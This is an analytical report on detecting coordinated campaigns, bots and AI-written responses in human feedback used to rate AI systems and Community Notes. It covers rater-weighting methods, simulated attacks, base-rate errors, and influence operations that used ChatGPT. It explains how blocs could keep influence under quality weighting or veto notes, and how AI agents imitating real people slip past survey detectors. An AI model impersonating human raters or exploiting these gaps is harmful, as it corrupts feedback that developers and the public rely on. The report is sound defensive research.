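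A sincere campaign could have produced several of the same signs. If a vaping group had appealed to its followers on social media, many would have answered only the questions about disposable vapes, left the comment boxes empty and truthfully said where they had heard about the consultation. Only the technical signs, the impossible path through the form and the rapid submissions from few addresses, point to automation. Outsiders can't check even these, because the health department hasn't disclosed its exact methods and, according to Bot Mutiny, withheld the metadata. The researchers thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign but could not establish who was behind it.

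The study doesn't identify the technology the senders used, although *The Guardian* called them AI bots. Ticking three boxes doesn't require a language model. The case is evidence that crude automation was enough to reverse an apparent majority, and that basic checks could catch it in 2023. It doesn't show whether those checks would catch an AI agent that fills in the form through an ordinary browser.

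According to the University of Bath, nobody had previously documented large-scale bot interference in an official health policy consultation, but there may be an earlier case. Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018) relayed a report that 255,000 comments to a US agency had come from four IP addresses. The comments followed four templates, three of which used language from a letter by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Anyone can copy a published letter, so the wording doesn't show that the charity was involved.

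AI companies' open calls are the closest equivalent in AI feedback, and they could record the same technical signs. A developer should be more careful with duplicates. In an earlier UK consultation on plain tobacco packaging, which Bot Mutiny also mentions, 665,989 of 668,433 responses were campaign responses. Deleting them all would have left 2,444 responses, no matter how many of the senders were real people.

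### Accounts, devices and time

A cluster of new accounts can mean that an operator has just created them, or that an appeal drew in people who had never rated AI answers and had to register. Old accounts are only slightly reassuring, since operators can buy or steal them. Account age is more useful when combined with evidence of repeat activity. Five hundred accounts that register in one night, vote on one topic and return together a month later deserve more attention than five hundred that register and never come back.

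Shared devices and networks are better evidence that one person is behind several accounts. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two marketplaces for online tasks. In the basic version of their paid survey, 40.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants. Xu and Malkin say this may indicate coordination, but students in one hall of residence or customers of one mobile provider can also share addresses. An operator can avoid the pattern by renting connections in many places. Detailed device data would help, but collecting it raises privacy problems.

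None of these checks would catch a movement whose 700 members each use their own phone, home connection and long-standing account. Device and network checks estimate how many people are behind the accounts, and here the correct estimate is 700. Most of these signs identify Sybil accounts and are weak evidence of whether real people have organised.

Time per rating used to be a standard test of effort. Someone who compares two 300-word answers in five seconds hasn't read them properly. But this test misses people who use AI. Xu and Malkin identified probable AI users mainly from repeated copying and pasting, or from their own admission. Those users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. Campaign members might be fast because they can look for a phrase given in a guide without reading the rest.

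Long sessions are similarly ambiguous. A person who rates answers for six hours could be a paid worker, an enthusiast or an activist, and a script can split its work into short visits. In the survey, the number of mouse clicks didn't help identify probable AI users, who averaged 71.8 clicks compared with 69.1 for the others. A rule based on frequent switching away from the survey page did a little better, agreeing with the main classification 79.9 per cent of the time. But a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed 76.9 per cent of the time, because 153 of the 199 people weren't suspected of using AI.

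Narrow interests were a prominent feature of the vaping responses. They are one of the harder signs for a campaign to hide without losing influence, because a campaign that rates everything puts most of its effort into unrelated topics. But specialists and people personally affected by an issue have narrow interests too. A sudden change in what an account rates is a better clue, although new accounts have no history to compare against, and an issue in the news could explain the change.

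### Comments written with AI

Campaigns could once be detected by the sentences their comments shared. Organisers still send out templates, but a member can now ask a chatbot to rewrite one, and a Sybil operator can have it produce a thousand versions. Exact matching misses both kinds of rewriting. Matching by meaning is more robust, but it can also link strangers whose comments are similar because they used similar chatbots. In the study by Xu and Malkin, the average similarity between answers to an open question was 0.535 among probable AI users and 0.347 among the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

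Detecting AI-written text is unreliable when the text is short. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models to pick out AI-written answers in surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models' average false-positive rates ranged from about 6 to 42 per cent, and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also generated likely AI answers in advance and looked for close matches. With a strict threshold, this method flagged 0.16 per cent of the answers from 2021 and 2.12 per cent of those from 2023 and 2024. It has few false positives, but probably misses anyone who gives the chatbot a personality or edits its answer.

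The hardest case is an AI agent that imitates a particular person throughout a survey. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built such agents from real people's answers to three surveys. The best existing text detectors ranked an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team then looked at patterns across all of a respondent's answers. In one survey, the agents filled in ten optional boxes, while people filled in two. The agents also varied the length of their answers less than people did.

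Combining four such patterns raised the figure to 75 per cent. With 5 per cent of humans wrongly flagged, the method caught 27.7 per cent of the AI respondents, compared with 12.0 per cent for the best existing detector. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were AI agents, it would flag about 28 of them and 45 of the 900 humans, so more than half of those flagged would be human.

How common AI-written responses are depends heavily on where respondents are recruited. Xu and Malkin flagged 8 per cent of participants from Prolific and 83.7 per cent from Mechanical Turk in the same survey, though they couldn't confirm who had used AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 per cent of 400 from a thirteenth. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues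 (2026) argue that warnings about AI contamination of surveys are overstated. Prolific has an interest in these findings, since it funded the 13-company study and employs one of Rothschild's co-authors. However, both that study and Xu and Malkin's survey show a wide gap between suppliers.

These surveys offered money, which gave respondents a strong reason to let a chatbot answer. Volunteers who answer an AI company's open call have less reason to save effort, though an operator who wants to influence the result has more reason to automate. Agents may also refuse. Xu and Malkin tried browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, which often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. An operator could presumably choose a more compliant model.

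AI use doesn't show whether a comment is sincere. Xu and Malkin could not distinguish people who had a chatbot write their answers from those who only had it correct their grammar. A campaign member with poor English might dictate a sincere opinion, ask ChatGPT to tidy it up, and then fail an AI-text test. These tests also can't be used on ratings without comments, such as a thumbs-up or an Arena vote.

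## Telling sincere campaigners from spammers and from people who merely agree

A developer may find a bloc through matching answers, a dense block in the co-rating graph or a burst of ratings, but still has to work out whether its members are spammers, campaigners or people who merely agree. Tests of effort and accuracy can pick out the spammers, but they don't help much in separating the other two groups, because both contain real people who read the answers and rate them honestly.

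The table shows the signs expected from each kind of rater. "Measured" means researchers or officials observed the sign in real accounts of roughly that kind, usually outside AI feedback. "Inferred" covers everything else, including simulations.

| Sign | Spammers | Sybil operators | Sincere campaigners | Like-minded, uncoordinated raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same item shown twice | Random answers change, fixed ones don't (inferred) | Same answer if scripted (inferred) | Steady on the cause, variable elsewhere (inferred) | Steady on the cause, variable elsewhere (inferred) |
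| Non-political check questions | Often wrong (inferred) | Wrong if a simple script answers (inferred) | Mostly right (inferred) | Mostly right (inferred) |
| Activity off the target topic | Whatever pays (inferred) | Little (measured) | Little among new recruits (inferred) | Depends on their interests (inferred) |
| Item changed so the cause no longer applies | No change (inferred) | No change, unless the script allows for it (inferred) | Rating changes (inferred) | Rating changes (inferred) |
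| Timing | Long runs of quick answers (inferred) | Accounts repeatedly act together (measured) | Burst after an appeal (inferred) | Burst after news (inferred) |
| Reasons given | AI text that resembles other workers' (measured) | None (measured) | Shared wording (measured) | Own wording, similar arguments (inferred) |

Only five of the 24 entries are based on measurements, which come from the vaping bots, the fake Facebook accounts, the paid survey takers who probably used AI, and the campaign responses about tobacco packaging. The last two columns differ only in off-topic activity, timing and wording. Campaigners can easily change their timing and wording, and many honest people also rate only one topic.

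A more carefully designed change to an item might separate them. The advocacy group's guide, for example, tells members to mark down answers about home schooling that don't mention parents' rights. A developer could write one answer that defends those rights without using the phrase, and another that uses the phrase but dismisses the rights. People who formed the concern themselves should prefer the first answer, while people who scan for the phrase might prefer the second. Members who understand and share the guide's reasoning would still look like everyone else who holds that view, so the test would find only those who follow the guide mechanically.

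### Repeated questions

Showing an item twice is a simple test for random answers, but ordinary people often fail it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people had rated identical or similar items on a 100-point scale. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100, and the harm of the same request in different words at 0.

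A single contradictory pair is therefore very weak evidence of spam. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that judging an individual takes 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, each person would have to rate roughly 190 to 400 items, which is realistic for paid annotators but not for the average Arena user.

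Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. One study measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. In simulations with five raters per prompt, filtering by consistency flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

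That percentage probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent people. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the published figure seems to combine the two counts. If so, removing only the less consistent raters flipped 17 prompts, or about 11 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

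Their measure can also rate campaigners as more consistent than careful raters. Someone who considers some privacy requests dangerous and others harmless will give varied ratings and so may count as inconsistent, while someone who follows a guide and rates every privacy request at 100 counts as perfectly consistent. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters could lose careful people and keep the campaigners.

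### Why a predictable partisan looks reliable

Many systems for combining ratings estimate how reliable each rater is and give reliable raters more influence. They usually judge reliability by agreement with the consensus. This works for questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog, but on a political question, a rater can agree with the consensus simply by belonging to the larger side.

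Statisticians have another standard method, called inverse-variance weighting, which gives more influence to people whose ratings a model predicts accurately. Suppose a partisan approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other. A model that knows their viewpoint might miss each rating by only 0.05. A more thoughtful rater checks the sources, sometimes approves notes from the other side, and is harder to predict, so the model misses by 0.4. The weights are

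partisan: 1 / 0.05² = 400,
thoughtful rater: 1 / 0.4² = 6.25.

This method gives the partisan rater 64 times as much weight. Goyal and colleagues found the same tendency in real Community Notes data, where a rater's weight rose sharply with the strength of their viewpoint. A campaign whose members follow instructions closely would do very well under this method.

### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

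Goyal and colleagues proposed Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, or QS-MF, to avoid this mistake. It extends the Community Notes viewpoint model by giving each rater a quality sensitivity, ρ, which describes how strongly their ratings respond to a note's quality once the model has accounted for their politics:

rating = overall mean + leniency + (ρ × note quality) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

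The standard model is the special case in which everyone has a ρ of 1. In QS-MF, software estimates ρ and note quality together:

1. It subtracts the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term from each rating. The remainder, d, should reflect the note's quality plus noise.
2. For each rater, it calculates ρ = (Σ dq + λ) / (Σ q² + λ), where q is each note's estimated quality. If the result is negative, ρ is 0.
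3. It estimates each note's quality again, giving more weight to raters with a high ρ.
4. It repeats these steps for five rounds.

The constant λ, about 2.2 under the paper's settings, pulls every rater's ρ towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence. Suppose every note has a quality of either 0.3 or −0.3. A rater who ignores quality has Σ dq near 0, so their ρ is about 0.83 after five ratings and 0.33 after fifty. A campaign that recruits new people for a handful of ratings each would therefore keep most of its influence.

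Experienced members can keep theirs too. Take someone who rates 100 notes exactly as their quality deserves, then marks down five good notes for the cause, with a d of −0.5 each time. Their ρ is

(100 × 0.09 − 5 × 0.15 + 2.2) / (105 × 0.09 + 2.2) ≈ 0.90.

They lose only a tenth of their influence.

Goyal and colleagues tested QS-MF on 45 million ratings that 412,381 people submitted on about 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To check whether sensitivity to quality is a stable trait, they split each person's ratings randomly in half and estimated the person's sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 across all raters with at least 20 ratings, at 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, and at 0.89 for those with 500 or more. The trait seems to be real, but the method can measure it precisely only for very active people. About 5 per cent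 of the raters in this test had 500 or more ratings.

Most of the estimated weights were moderate, with a median of 1.01 and a first percentile of 0.48. Raters with strong viewpoints had only slightly lower weights on average (the correlation was −0.075), so the method doesn't simply reduce their influence.

On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, QS-MF also reached the same accuracy as the standard model with 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings. Accuracy here means how close each model's early estimate of a note's quality was to its own later one. The researchers acknowledge that a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also do well on this test.

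### Simulated attacks on QS-MF

The paper's best detection results are for raters who ignore quality altogether. The researchers replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 real raters with partisan, random or always-positive ones. These simulated attackers ended up with average weights of 0.48 to 0.62, while honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. The AUC was about 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen honest rater had a higher ρ than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time. On fully synthetic data, where the researchers knew each note's true quality, the AUC ranged from 0.949 to 0.967.

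A sincere campaigner is not much like these attackers, because most campaigners presumably care about quality on most subjects. Another of the paper's tests comes closer to simulating sincere campaigners. Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters who shared a side and had each submitted at least 50 ratings. They kept those ratings and had each group also give the lowest score to between 10 and 80 highly rated notes from the other side.

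QS-MF reduced the damage to the targeted notes by 8 to 39 per cent compared with the standard model. The paper measures damage as the square of how far a note's score moves, which makes the improvement look larger. The scores themselves typically moved only about 4 to 22 per cent less. Members with a good record on other notes kept enough influence to do most of the harm they could have done before.

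The researchers point out that an adversary could build up such a record deliberately. Developers could make this harder by starting everyone at a ρ near 0 and requiring them to earn influence. That would reduce the influence of a sudden influx of recruits, but also of every honest newcomer, and the system would need more ratings to reach a decision.

### When the campaign disputes the consensus

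"Quality" in this model is an estimate of how much a note appeals to raters after allowing for their viewpoints. Such broad approval often goes with accuracy but can't replace it, which matters when a campaign's main complaint is that the consensus is wrong.

Suppose a patients' group believes that chatbots understate the side effects of a drug. The dispute is unrelated to left and right, so the viewpoint term doesn't explain it. One member marks down answers that most people rate well and approves ones they rate badly, each time with a d of 0.5 in the opposite direction from quality. If q is again 0.3 or −0.3, the member's ρ falls to 0 after 15 ratings, whether or not the group is right about the drug.

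Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who spots a flaw most people miss will regain influence once other raters recognise it. That could work for a public note about a developing story. It is less likely to work for AI training, because a developer might use the ratings before anyone else learns about the flaw, and other users may never see the answer. For factual disputes, the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a review of the medical literature.

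A group can also move the consensus. If the patients supply most of the ratings on answers about the drug, their view becomes the estimate of quality, and people who disagree lose influence. Goyal and colleagues recognise this weakness and don't claim that QS-MF removes every incentive for strategic rating.

### The Los Angeles vote count

In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the rumour to a lag in the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent Karen Bass, 60 seconds before it added votes for Pratt's group, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870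 votes and Bass received 12,850.

DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, and many linked to official results or independent tallies of them. X showed none of the 60. The notes had plenty of ratings, but NoteTracker, a research dashboard, classified nearly all of them as having no consensus.

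A deadlock like this can happen without an organised effort to bury corrections, even though it can look like one. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If most raters on one side distrust election officials, they can each reject the notes for that reason without communicating. DiResta attributes the deadlock to this kind of partisan distrust, but she didn't test whether some raters had also coordinated.

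If the viewpoint model predicts the rejections from how people had rated earlier notes, shared politics is enough to explain them. If the ratings of those who rejected the notes are correlated in ways the model doesn't explain, that would be a reason to look further, though a shared distrust of institutions could also cause it.

The case also shows the limits of rewarding raters for tracking quality. A deadlocked note's estimated quality stays near 0, so its ratings barely affect anyone's ρ. A rater's ρ would be almost the same whether they correctly approved all 51 accurate notes or rejected them all.

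### Honest minorities as outliers

Developers often treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a common practice of removing items that annotators disagree on, or giving them less weight. Removing the people who often disagree with the majority is riskier still, because it can exclude a minority who rate as carefully as everyone else.

Suppose raters judge 50 items, and a minority honestly holds the opposite view from the majority on 15 of them. Because of mistakes, each rater gives their own group's answer only 90 per cent of the time. Majority members therefore agree with the majority's answers about 90 per cent of the time, and minority members about 66 per cent. A developer who removes everyone below 75 per cent agreement will remove about 0.1 per cent of the majority and 99 per cent of the minority.

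The remaining data will then look better by the usual standards because agreement has gone up, but it will give a reward model almost no evidence that the other view exists. A campaign for the majority view would pass, as it would with the likelihood test.

Repeated items and non-political check questions are fairer to minorities, because they don't require anyone to share the majority's opinions. In PluriHarms, politics, age, education and other personal traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so that dataset gives no sign that a consistency filter would mainly affect one political side. The check questions still need care, because a question about whether an answer is "helpful" may mean "informative" to one person and "emotionally supportive" to another. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people who apply different meanings consistently will pass every consistency test.

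### 450 hits and 995 false alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly accuse innocent people if campaigners are rare. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 raters belong to a campaign, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everybody else. It produces

0.90 × 500 = 450 hits,
0.01 × 99,500 = 995 false alarms.

Only 450 of the 1,445 flagged people, or 31 per cent, are campaigners. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 50 honest raters, a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent.

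This problem can be easy to miss when the AUC is high. If the scores of good and bad raters follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches about half of the bad raters when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. With the same 500 campaigners, it would catch about 250 and wrongly flag 995 good raters.

Requiring two signs of campaigning instead of one greatly reduces false alarms if the tests' errors are independent. Two tests with the original error rates would both flag 405 campaigners and about ten honest raters. But honest people flagged by one test may well be flagged by another for the same reason. Suppose all 995 false alarms came from a like-minded community of 5,000 people, and half of those flagged also rated in the same burst because they followed the same news. Both tests would then flag about 500 honest raters, more than the 405 campaigners.

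The detector is more useful for finding out whether there is a campaign. Without a campaign, it would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 raters, and if the errors are independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than about 60. A count of 1,445 would be strong evidence that something had changed, even though the developer couldn't tell which 450 people were responsible. This inference depends on knowing the false-positive rate very precisely, because a rate of 1.45 per cent would produce about the same count with no campaign.

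### Testing a detector without a list of campaigners

To estimate these error rates, a developer needs some raters whose role they already know. Confessions are one source, and FINDCOLLUDERS had 36 people who admitted to copying. Sincere campaigners may be even more willing to talk, because many see nothing wrong with what they did. A developer could ask raters whether anyone had suggested that they rate an answer, or ask an advocacy group whether it had emailed its members. People in secretive campaigns would be less likely to confess, so a detector tuned on confessions might mainly find groups that don't try to hide.

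Planted groups avoid this problem because the researcher knows who belongs to them. Most studies simulate the members, as Jecmen and colleagues did with their bidding rings. A better test would be to recruit real volunteers who share a political view and give a random half of them a guide and an appeal to rate certain answers, while the rest rate as they normally do. If the detector flagged 45 of 50 organised volunteers, it would mostly be detecting their politics if it also flagged 40 of 50 unorganised ones, but it would be detecting the organising if it flagged only two of them.

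A developer who tests a detector with a planted group can't tell how many of the other people it flags are innocent, because some of them may belong to a real campaign. Confirming a very low false-positive rate also requires testing the detector on many people known to be honest. If it flagged none of 3,000 such people, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below 0.1 per cent, which is twice the rate needed in the earlier example.

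Researchers can easily repeat simulated attacks at any scale, but the attackers behave as the researchers imagine. In the coordinated attacks on QS-MF, every member gave every target the lowest score, whereas real volunteers would skip some targets, arrive late and occasionally disagree with the organiser. The correlation of 0.89 between two halves of an active person's ratings shows that QS-MF measures something lasting about that person, but a committed activist would have lasting habits too, so stable ratings don't rule out campaigning.

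### Sincere people working for a hidden organiser

The evidence is harder to interpret when sincere people act for someone whose identity they don't know. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". By this definition, an operation can be covert even if everyone who carries out its work is honest.

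OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations. In one, Russian operators used a fabricated identity to run a "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to OpenAI, the local staff they recruited "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of what the centre published appeared to be these employees' original research. Meanwhile, the operators used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

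The other operation used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. These journalists resemble Sybil accounts because their identities were invented. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

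Operators can also attach themselves to a cause without recruiting anyone. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They posted these complaints with links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans share the concern, and OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. A developer who found a few such accounts in a bloc would have good reason to discount them, but not to assume the rest of the bloc was fake.

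The signs that exposed related accounts on X were typical of Sybil operators. The accounts were created in late 2025, had few posts and few or no followers, and quoted the same message within hours of one another. The employees in Latin America would presumably show none of these signs, because they were real people doing real work.

A list of real names doesn't prove that those people took part. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's August report promoted the International Burke Institute, which listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, among its affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

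None of these operations is known to have targeted AI feedback. If one did, it could hire local people to rate chatbot answers about Ukraine, using prompts it chose, and their honest ratings wouldn't reveal who was behind it. In the cases OpenAI reported, much of the evidence came from the operators' use of ChatGPT, including the languages they wrote in, the VPNs they used to hide their location and the internal reports they asked the model to edit. A developer investigating a suspicious bloc would likewise need to find out who chose the prompts and who paid for the work.

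## Community Notes: detection and cross-viewpoint scoring in use

X can't investigate who is behind every group of raters before it decides whether to show a correction. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), its Community Notes programme has about 1.5 million raters and three million notes, all of which the software rescores every hour. X assumes that some raters will organise, so it uses a score that discounts one-sided support and adds several checks for coordination. It also publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can test Community Notes far more thoroughly than they can test Arena or the thumbs buttons in a chatbot.

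### Raters as judges of AI writing

Since 2025 the same raters have also judged notes written by AI systems, so Community Notes now collects feedback on AI as well as checking facts. R Street counted about 1.72 million ratings on AI notes in seven months. AI's share of new notes rose from 0.2 per cent in September 2025 to 12.7 per cent in March 2026. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human notes were rated helpful.

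Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. The most common reason for marking an AI note as unhelpful was that the post didn't need a note (50.6 per cent of such ratings, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes). In one case, an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

In the best-documented use of this feedback, developers look at how their notes did and adjust the software. One developer found that his first version showed too many mediocre or bad notes, so he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions, and the results improved. According to X's developer documentation, developers can retrieve their software's notes and have drafts evaluated before submitting them. X also gives the best-performing AI writers access to more posts, along with feedback on how people rated their notes. A campaign that changes which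 notes succeed could therefore influence the AI writers even if nobody trains a model directly on the ratings.

### How one-sided support disappears from the score

Bridging means scoring that rewards items approved by raters who usually disagree. X does this with the viewpoint model described earlier, which separates a note's quality from its appeal to one side. A note normally needs a quality score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear under a post.

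One-sided approval could mean that a note is good or that it pleases one side. The software tends to attribute such approval to viewpoint because it penalises a large quality term five times as heavily as a large viewpoint term. Laprevotte calculates that the quality penalty works like about nine "ghost ratings" that pull every new note's quality towards zero.

For a small example, suppose the overall mean and leniency add up to 0.3 for everybody. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and leaves 0.7 to explain, while a "not helpful" rating counts as 0 and leaves −0.3. Each rater has a viewpoint, f, of either 0.5 or −0.5. If these numbers stay fixed, the software picks the note's quality q and viewpoint v that make

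Σ (d − q − f × v)² + 9q² + 1.8v²

as small as possible, where d is the part of each rating left to explain.

| Ratings | Quality | Viewpoint | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from each side | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 helpful, all from one side | 0.28 | 0.71 | No |
| 1,000 helpful, all from one side | 0.31 | 0.77 | No |
| 10 helpful from each side, 4 not helpful from one side | 0.399 | 0.18 | No |

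In the first row, both sides responded in the same way, so viewpoint doesn't account for any of the ratings and the quality is 0.7 × 20 / (20 + 9) = 0.48. In the second and third rows, every rater has a viewpoint of 0.5, so any combination with q + 0.5v = 0.7 fits the ratings perfectly. Explaining them by quality alone would add a penalty of 4.41, while a quality of 0.31 and a viewpoint of 0.78 add only 1.96. Adding more supporters with the same viewpoint never raises the quality above about 0.31, so a thousand people from one side produce a lower quality score than twenty from both sides.

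The last row shows the drawback of this rule. Four opponents were enough to hide a note with twenty supporters, because the note was only slightly above the threshold and needed approval from both sides. A bloc that can't easily promote a note alone can still withhold its side's approval. The Los Angeles vote count led to this kind of deadlock, whether or not anyone organised it.

The ghost ratings also delay good notes. In the example, a note with unanimous and balanced support needs twelve ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed every other check in X's core scoring model, and found that 34 per cent had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44 per cent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Since late 2025 X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so a note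 can now appear without reaching a quality of 0.40 in the core model.

### Extra checks before a note appears

A bloc of moderates can get past the basic score. If the forty one-sided supporters had viewpoints of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the note's quality and viewpoint would both be about 0.49, and it would pass. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that would stop the note by requiring at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from people on each side of zero.

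X also rescores notes without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. With 1.3 million raters, that would exclude about 1,300 people. A note whose score then falls too low needs more ratings before X shows it. This limits the influence of a small group of very active raters, whether or not they coordinate.

A newer check rescores each note using only the ratings X asked for, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. People can rate any note they come across, but X also uses notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help" to ask some contributors to rate particular notes. An organiser can send members to a note but can't choose whom X asks, so unrequested ratings are much like responses to an open consultation, and requested ratings are like those from an invited sample.

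These three checks can only hold a note back. They can't restore a good note that a bloc has blocked, even if the people X asked found it helpful. That may be reasonable for a platform whose priority is to avoid showing false corrections, but it does little to prevent the veto in the last row of the table.

X has another filter that could affect people who bury notes, because it judges raters by their record. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, gives the formula

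score = (s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of a rater's eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many abusive notes the rater called helpful. A rater needs at least 0.66 to count in the second round of scoring. Someone with 14 matches in 20 eligible ratings has a score of 0.70 and passes, while someone with 13 has 0.65 and doesn't. One helpful rating on an abusive note would cut the first person's score to 0.20.

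This filter is less effective against a veto because of the rule for which ratings are eligible. A rating counts towards the score only if the note eventually reached a status of helpful or not helpful. If a group keeps a good note undecided, its members' ratings of that note never count against them. The rating must normally also come before the note's first verdict, so that people can't improve their record by copying known results. As a result, voting down a note already on display normally can't hurt a person's record either.

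### What X does with correlated ratings

Correlated-rater detection is the safeguard most similar to the methods in the earlier sections, and secondary accounts disagree about what happens to the ratings it flags. X announced an expanded version in May 2025. According to the announcement, quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X prevents ratings with "anomalous correlations" from helping a note reach helpful status. Social Media Today took this to mean that X treats coordinated ratings "as if they all came from the same user", which would merge a group into a single rater, but the passage it quotes from X doesn't mention merging.

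Selvam and colleagues give a more specific account, and four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. According to the paper, X may drop flagged ratings entirely, or it may rescore the note without them and check whether its quality changes a lot. The best available evidence therefore suggests that X does not merge flagged ratings.

The difference matters most to people whom X flags by mistake. FINDCOLLUDERS, the algorithm for catching workers who copied product ratings, counted each detected group as one rater, so the group's members kept a little influence. If X drops the ratings of a like-minded community that it mistook for a coordinated group, the community's honest members lose all influence on that note.

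X also said in the announcement that the system uses only public data and doesn't secretly restrict accounts. The public data contain ratings and their times but no IP addresses or device records, so the system has to infer coordination from behaviour. Anyone can inspect it, which is unusual for an anti-manipulation system. But neither X's announcement nor Selvam and colleagues' description includes a false-positive rate.

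### Two attempts to hide notes

The clearest real cases involve groups that tried to remove notes rather than promote them. In March 2025 a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The post claimed without support that Jacqueline Kennedy had used methamphetamine. The note had become visible about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost its helpful status about a day after the appeal, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

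This is close to a sincere campaign, since the organiser made the request publicly and many subscribers may have believed that the note was wrong. The sequence of events doesn't prove that the appeal worked, though. Many more people see and rate a note once X displays it, and Selvam and colleagues point out that a poor note can lose its status as a result, without any organised effort. A good note on a divisive subject could presumably lose its status the same way.

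The other group was much smaller. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that protected 84 tweets by Conservative politicians and party accounts during the 2024 UK election. They posted "No Note Needed" notes, sometimes with identical wording, and voted down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on those tweets. An unusually high share of visible notes on these tweets later disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, which might have belonged to five committed supporters or to one person. It also found that some of the group's objections were correct.

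That comparison with the usual rate makes Indicator's evidence stronger than the story of a single note. But it doesn't show how many notes would have survived without the five accounts, because politicians' tweets attract partisan raters anyway, especially before an election. Both cases began before X expanded its correlated-rater detection in May 2025, so they can't show how well the current version works.

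### Simulated raters who bury good notes

In a simulation, researchers don't have to guess raters' intentions, because they decide which raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, generated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings distributed in a pattern copied from real data. They gave each note a true quality and ran X's published algorithm on the ratings, so they could count how many good notes it failed to publish.

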